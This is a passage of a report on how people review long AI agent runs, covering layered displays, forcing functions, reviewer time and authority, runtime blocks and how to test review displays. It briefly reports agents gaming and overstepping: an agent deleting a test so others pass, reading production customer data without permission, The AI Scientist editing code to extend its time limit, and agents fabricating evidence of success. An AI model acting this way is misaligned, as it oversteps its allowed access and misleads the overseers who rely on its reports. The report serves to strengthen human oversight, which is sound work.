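The word "reviewed" on an approved run could mean that someone read the overview or that someone read all 480 steps. A useful record is more specific:

> **Opened because of the list:** 6 segments
> **Opened at random:** 4 segments
> **Claims checked against steps:** 3 of 4. Not checked: "results matched"
> **Not opened:** 30 segments (360 steps)
> **Problems found:** steps 212 and 341

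If the team finds another problem later, they can see whether a reviewer missed it or never opened the segment. If the reviewer never opened it, the team may need a new rule. If the reviewer opened it and missed the problem, the team may need better labels, more time or a second reader.

### Making reviewers think before they agree

A rule can make somebody open a segment but can't make them read it carefully. Designers have tried to encourage careful reading with *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt people to make them think before continuing. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). People looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once, while others had to make their own choice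 first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

The study analyzed data from 199 people. When the AI was wrong, those with a forcing function identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately. But people without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Across all questions, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others.

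People also found the systems with forcing functions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing functions mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, which is a problem if a company wants every reviewer to meet the same standard.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists forcing among the methods with a positive influence, but cites only one study in that entry. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), 34 people answered personnel questions with the help of an AI that sometimes invented facts. Neither writing their own answer first nor reading the source document first offset the harm from these errors.

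In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to reviewing an agent run. They gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

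No group did significantly better than the one without any questions. The group with the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group the most, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. But after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those who answered these questions were less accurate than those who had none. People rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, though it had no measurable advantage. A team therefore shouldn't judge such a feature by whether its reviewers find it useful.

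### Reading some steps before the overview

The reviewer can read the random sample before the overview, because the sample doesn't depend on it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order on 278 people who rated four products. Everyone read a product description, an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, but half saw the summary before the reviews and half after. By their model's estimates, the summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The influence of the actual reviews hardly depended on the order.

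People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28%.

These averages exaggerate what a reviewer would gain by waiting, because negative summaries caused most of the effect. The same model implies that a positive summary, which is more like the overview of the payment-service run, moved people by only about 0.3 points when it came first and 0.15 when it came second. But the participants read the reviews whatever the summary said, so the reviews could still change their minds. An agent's overview can do more harm if it leads the reviewer to open nothing.

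People who judge first can still be swayed by what they see next. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average, their final estimates moved about halfway toward the AI's, and they seemed to rely on it more under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is usually right, but a hurried reviewer might give up a sound suspicion after reading a confident overview.

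### Required opening and clicking through

A display can block approval until the reviewer has opened the listed segments. This is easy to build and enforce, but the reviewer can satisfy it with six quick clicks. Even people who keep a section open longer may only skim it, as the students with the fisheye display did.

People sometimes look into more than they have to. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group with questions about assumptions had to look into at least one step of the plan and looked into several on average. But they were paid for an hour of their time and had only five tasks, unlike a reviewer with a queue of runs.

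A question about the steps is harder to click through without opening them. For "Compare query results", the display could include the question "Which accounts did the agent use here, and who allowed it to use them?" The reviewer can't answer without finding step 341. The question also gives them a specific target, and people miss specific targets less often than vague ones.

Too many questions would soon become a nuisance. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing functions can make people rely on automation even more uncritically, as well as "alert fatigue" among physicians. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest methods only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In the payment-service run, that could mean asking questions only for the six listed segments.

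### Responsibility without time or authority

A manager who adopts this whole procedure could still make oversight worse by holding users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the time, authority or resources to prevent them. Passi and Singh object that companies often do this. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, which assured users that they were "always in control". Users who are given responsibility without the means to prevent failures become what researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

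The amount of reading alone can make such a duty unrealistic. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five Magentic-One agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

For the payment-service run, the procedure takes about 75 minutes: 36 for the listed segments, 24 for the random ones, 12 for checking four claims and 3 for the record. One person can review six such runs in a working day. If a manager assigns twenty, each gets 24 minutes, which isn't enough for the listed segments alone. The record would show that the reviewer skipped most of the procedure, and the company could use it to blame them. To be fair to the reviewer, the record should also include how much time they had and who set that limit.

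Reviewers need authority as well as time, because a reviewer who finds the problem at step 341 can't contain it without the power to cancel the agent's password. Passi and Singh advise companies to specify who can stop an agent, cancel its passwords, demand a new run or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They also want companies to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

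The fieldwork is better evidence for how hard reviewing is than for how companies assign blame. The lab team examined agents' work as part of its job testing them, so it had time and expertise that many users lack. If the team found checking difficult, an ordinary user with a deadline will probably find it harder.

### When more reading is the wrong answer

A review after the run comes too late to undo some harm. A company can restore the deleted test, but it can't reverse the harm done when the agent read customer data. The company should prevent actions like this by limiting what the agent can do or requiring approval during the run.

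| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a test that has a backup copy | Yes | Open the segment afterwards |
| Read customer data in the production system | No | Block access from the agent's machine |
| Send a message to a customer | No | Ask for approval before sending |
| Give another account more permissions | Only partly, if someone has already used them | Ask for approval, then check afterwards |

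A block has to be something the agent can't change or get around. Passi and Singh recount how The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An instruction not to use the production database would be similarly weak if the password was still in an old settings file. Removing the password and blocking the connection would have prevented step 341 without anyone reading anything.

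Approval during the run suits actions that are sometimes necessary, and it is the idea behind the pauses in Pista, the spreadsheet agent. But the user has to judge the situation while the agent waits, with less information than a later reviewer would have. Frequent requests are also easy to ignore. The payment-service agent used the test database in 140 steps, and a user who had to approve each one would probably stop reading the requests long before step 341. A single request, for the production login, would have been much harder to overlook.

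Both controls require somebody to foresee the danger. Passi and Singh note that brief instructions leave too much to the agent, while instructions that cover every important detail defeat the purpose of delegating the work. A company can easily foresee the danger of an agent entering its production system, but it is less likely to foresee that the agent will delete a test to make the others pass. A ban on changing tests would also have stopped legitimate repairs.

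## Testing a layered display before relying on it

Before relying on a layered display, a team can test it on runs whose problems are already known. The published user studies can't replace this test, because faults were probably much more common in those studies than they are in routine safety reviews.

### Four displays of the same runs

The test shows the same runs to different reviewers in four ways:

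| Display | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| Flat trace | Read or search all the steps in order |
| Overview alone | Read the top level, with nothing to open |
| Full layered display | Open any level |
| Layered display with required opening | Open any level, but approve the run only after opening the segments on a list of risky actions |

Comparing the flat trace with the full layered display shows whether layering helps. If reviewers do no better with the full display than with the overview alone, the lower levels aren't helping them. The version that requires reviewers to open the lower levels shows how many problems they otherwise miss because they stop early.

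All the displays except the overview-only one should contain the same information. If the layered display has a list of deleted files, the flat trace needs one too, or the test will measure the value of the list.

Reviewers also need the agent's original instructions. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues had a model read the beginnings of coding runs and say whether the agent had already made an error it would not recover from. The model recognized 18% of these cases when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also knew the main requirements.

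Each reviewer can use several displays, in random order, but should see each run only once. Reviewers shouldn't learn their results until the end, because they seldom get such feedback at work. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results halfway through and 51% afterward, though practice may explain part of the rise.

### Planting problems and checking the sound runs

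Naturally occurring problems are the best test material, but a team may not have enough of them. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a way to plant more by restarting the agent from a random step in a run with an instruction to make a particular kind of error. The later steps then follow from the error, which they wouldn't if someone had edited a finished log. The team has to remove the instruction from the trace before a model summarizes it.

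Planted errors can be too easy to spot. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a collection of phone tasks in which a reflection and a fix immediately follow each planted error. Those runs average under four steps, while the median error in the paper's own test set lasts 17 steps. A team should therefore include some problems that occurred naturally and report the results for them separately.

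The problems should also first appear at different levels of the display. Once the summaries exist, two people who haven't seen any reviews can record the highest level that contains a sign of each problem. For example, in the ordinary summaries of the payment-service run, the first hint of the problem at step 341 is the phrase "real customer records" in a segment summary. The team can then choose similar numbers of problems that first appear in the overview, in a subgoal summary, in a segment summary and only in the steps.

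Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, found errors in 54% of successful runs by teams of agents, although these errors had not decided the outcome. If a test of the display treats successful runs as error-free, it will count some real errors that reviewers find as false alarms. Someone should check these runs beforehand and recheck every apparent false alarm afterwards, without knowing which display the reviewer had used. Even careful labels are incomplete. Two people who audited 45 of the runs in *MASIF* found 21 errors that the labels had missed, and only five of these were found by both.

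People also disagree about what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labeled each of 536 failures and a fourth made the final decision. The final label matched all three annotators' labels in only 35% of cases and matched none in 19%. Clear violations, such as deleting an existing test when the instructions forbid it, make a better answer key than doubtful judgments about quality.

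### What to record

For every review, the team should record:

- the verdict, and the steps the reviewer objected to
- the time taken
- how confident the reviewer was and how thoroughly they think they checked
- which items they opened, and how long each step was on the screen
- the deepest level they reached

The objections matter because someone who rejects the payment-service run over a badly named file has reached the right verdict without finding either problem. Their objection is still a false alarm.

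A test should average confidence separately for right approvals, wrong approvals, right rejections and wrong rejections. In Microsoft's controlled test, confidence rose most for wrong approvals, which an overall average would have hidden. The question about thoroughness may be more useful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were about equally confident whether they had caught a defect or missed it, but they rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.1 out of 5 when they caught it and 3.5 when they missed it. Eye tracking is probably not worth the trouble, since general patterns of eye movement did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

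### Three causes of a miss

A low detection rate doesn't tell the designer what to repair. With the record of opened items, the team can sort every miss by asking two questions:

1. Did the reviewer have the bad step on the screen? If so, they opened it but did not notice the problem.
2. If not, did the overview contain a sign of the problem? If it did, the problem was signalled but not opened. Otherwise it was absent from the overview.

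Here are invented results for 100 reviews of bad runs with each of two displays. Each run has one problem, and everyone who found it had opened the step that contains it.

| Result | Full layered display | With required opening |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 50 | 62 |
| Missed: absent from the overview, not opened | 24 | 16 |
| Missed: signalled, not opened | 14 | 0 |
| Missed: opened, not noticed | 12 | 22 |

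With the full layered display, the largest group of misses comes from the summaries, so the designer should improve those first, for example by adding facts from the logs. Clearer labels could prevent some of the 14 misses in which the reviewer ignored a sign. Reviewers may need more time or a specific question about the segment to catch the 12 problems they opened but didn't notice.

Requiring reviewers to open segments raised the number who reached the bad step from 62 to 84, but only 12 more found the problem. The other ten reached the step and still missed it. A team that measured only which segments were opened would have overestimated the benefit.

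The bottom row mixes people who overlooked the step with people who read it and thought it was fine. Similarly, some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had evidence of a defect in front of them and misinterpreted it. After the last review, the team can show reviewers the steps they missed and ask whether they remember each one and what they thought of it. Their memories may be unreliable, but an answer like "I assumed it had permission" suggests a different repair than "I don't remember that step."

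### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose reviewers find 50% of problems with the flat trace, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a real one. The number of judgments needed for each display is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

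where p<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, p<sub>2</sub> is 0.7 and their average, p̄, is 0.6. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.693 + 0.84 \times 0.678)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 93$$

These have to be judgments of bad runs, because sound runs provide no information about hits. Microsoft's controlled test had 48 judgments per display, more than the other display comparisons that graded people's verdicts, but only 24 were of wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, a test with 24 judgments of wrong answers per display has about a 29% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had little statistical power. A later comparison of two agent interfaces, in *Task-State Governance* (2026), had 37 participants.

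The figure of 93 also assumes that the judgments are independent, but a careful reviewer tends to catch several problems and a careless one few. If each person judges m bad runs, and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments, the team has to multiply n by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four bad runs per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The team then needs 149 judgments, or 38 people, for each display. It needs fewer if everyone uses both displays, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

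Results vary by problem as well as by person. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. The team would learn little about other runs from 93 reviews of the same bad run, so it should use dozens of different problems. It should also name its main comparison in advance. If it compares three displays with the flat trace and divides the 5% false-positive risk equally among the comparisons, the number of reviews needed rises from 93 to 125.

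A realistic rate of problems makes the test much more expensive:

| Share of runs with a problem | Reviews per display | Hours for four displays, at 30 minutes a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 186 | 372 |
| 1 in 10 | 930 | 1,860 |

It would take less time to compare all four displays on a set where half the runs are bad, then test only the best one against the flat trace on a set where one run in ten is bad. The first stage takes 372 hours and the second takes 930. The second stage is important because people miss a larger share of problems when they are rare, and the size of this effect may differ between displays.

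### Public collections of runs

According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts needed about 31 minutes to label each run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. At that pace, a run of 480 steps would take seven and a half hours. Several research groups have published labeled runs that a team could use instead of labeling its own.

The best-known collection is MAST-Data, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. TELBench, from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), contains research runs divided into segments. *ReCast* (2026) describes AFTraj-2K, which mixes coding, mathematics and general tasks, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes Who&When, an older set of failures. The coding runs in *Failure as a Process* are also public.

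| Collection | Runs | What the labels mark | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST-Data | 1,642 | Which of 14 kinds of failure occurred | Labels don't give the step, and a model wrote most of them |
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | The decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign | Half of the failed runs have 27 steps or fewer |
| TELBench | 1,000 | Every segment with a harmful error | About 12 segments per run, and no run without an error |
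| AFTraj-2K | 1,114 failed, 1,162 successful | The decisive error | 11.5 turns on average |
| Who&When | 184 | The decisive error | Every run failed |

MAST-Data is the least suitable of these despite its size. It has no marked steps, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer opened the right segment. The model that wrote its labels found 77% of the failures that experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

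The coding runs are the most useful. In 26% of the failures, or about 300 runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success. A team can use these runs to test whether the overview repeats the agent's false claim and whether reviewers catch it. But the agents used models from 2025, which may make different mistakes from current models. The successful runs need checking too, since in 71% of them the agent made at least one error and recovered.

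None of these collections resembles a run that lasted for days, and their labels mainly cover mistakes in the work, not actions like reading customer data without permission. To cover these cases, the team needs runs of its own. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labeling runs step by step, in which a model and a person answer the same questions. Two models agreed on 91% of labels in one collection, but they can agree on a wrong label, so a person should still confirm the answer key.

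### Language models as stand-in reviewers

A language model could do 3,720 reviews in a day, but to replace people in this test, it would have to miss the same problems they do and respond to a change of display as they do. There is no direct evidence that models do this when reviewing agent runs, and results from related tasks are discouraging.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with published data on how often people accept an AI's answer instead of looking it up. The best model's rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference and an expected 3.5 for repeating the study with people. A test of displays depends on differences like these. The models were from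 2024, so newer ones may do better. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated users with people in four countries, also concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins.

A model reading the display will probably miss different problems than a person would. It doesn't get tired or bored after thirty sound runs, and it may read every word of a segment that a person would skim. If it receives the display as text, it gets a red icon as an ordinary word. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A model from the same family as the summarizer could also share its blind spots and approve an overview that would make a person suspicious.

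Models can still help prepare the test. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), simulated participants flagged 82 possible flaws in a study's design before real people took part. A model can also read only the overview and list every problem it finds. If several strong models find no sign of a planted problem, it is probably absent from the overview, regardless of how people would have read it.

Before using models as reviewers, a team should compare their misses with people's, problem by problem. Suppose people and a model each miss half of the problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 25% of the problems. An overlap close to 25% therefore means that the model's misses don't help predict which problems people will miss, even though its overall detection rate matches theirs.
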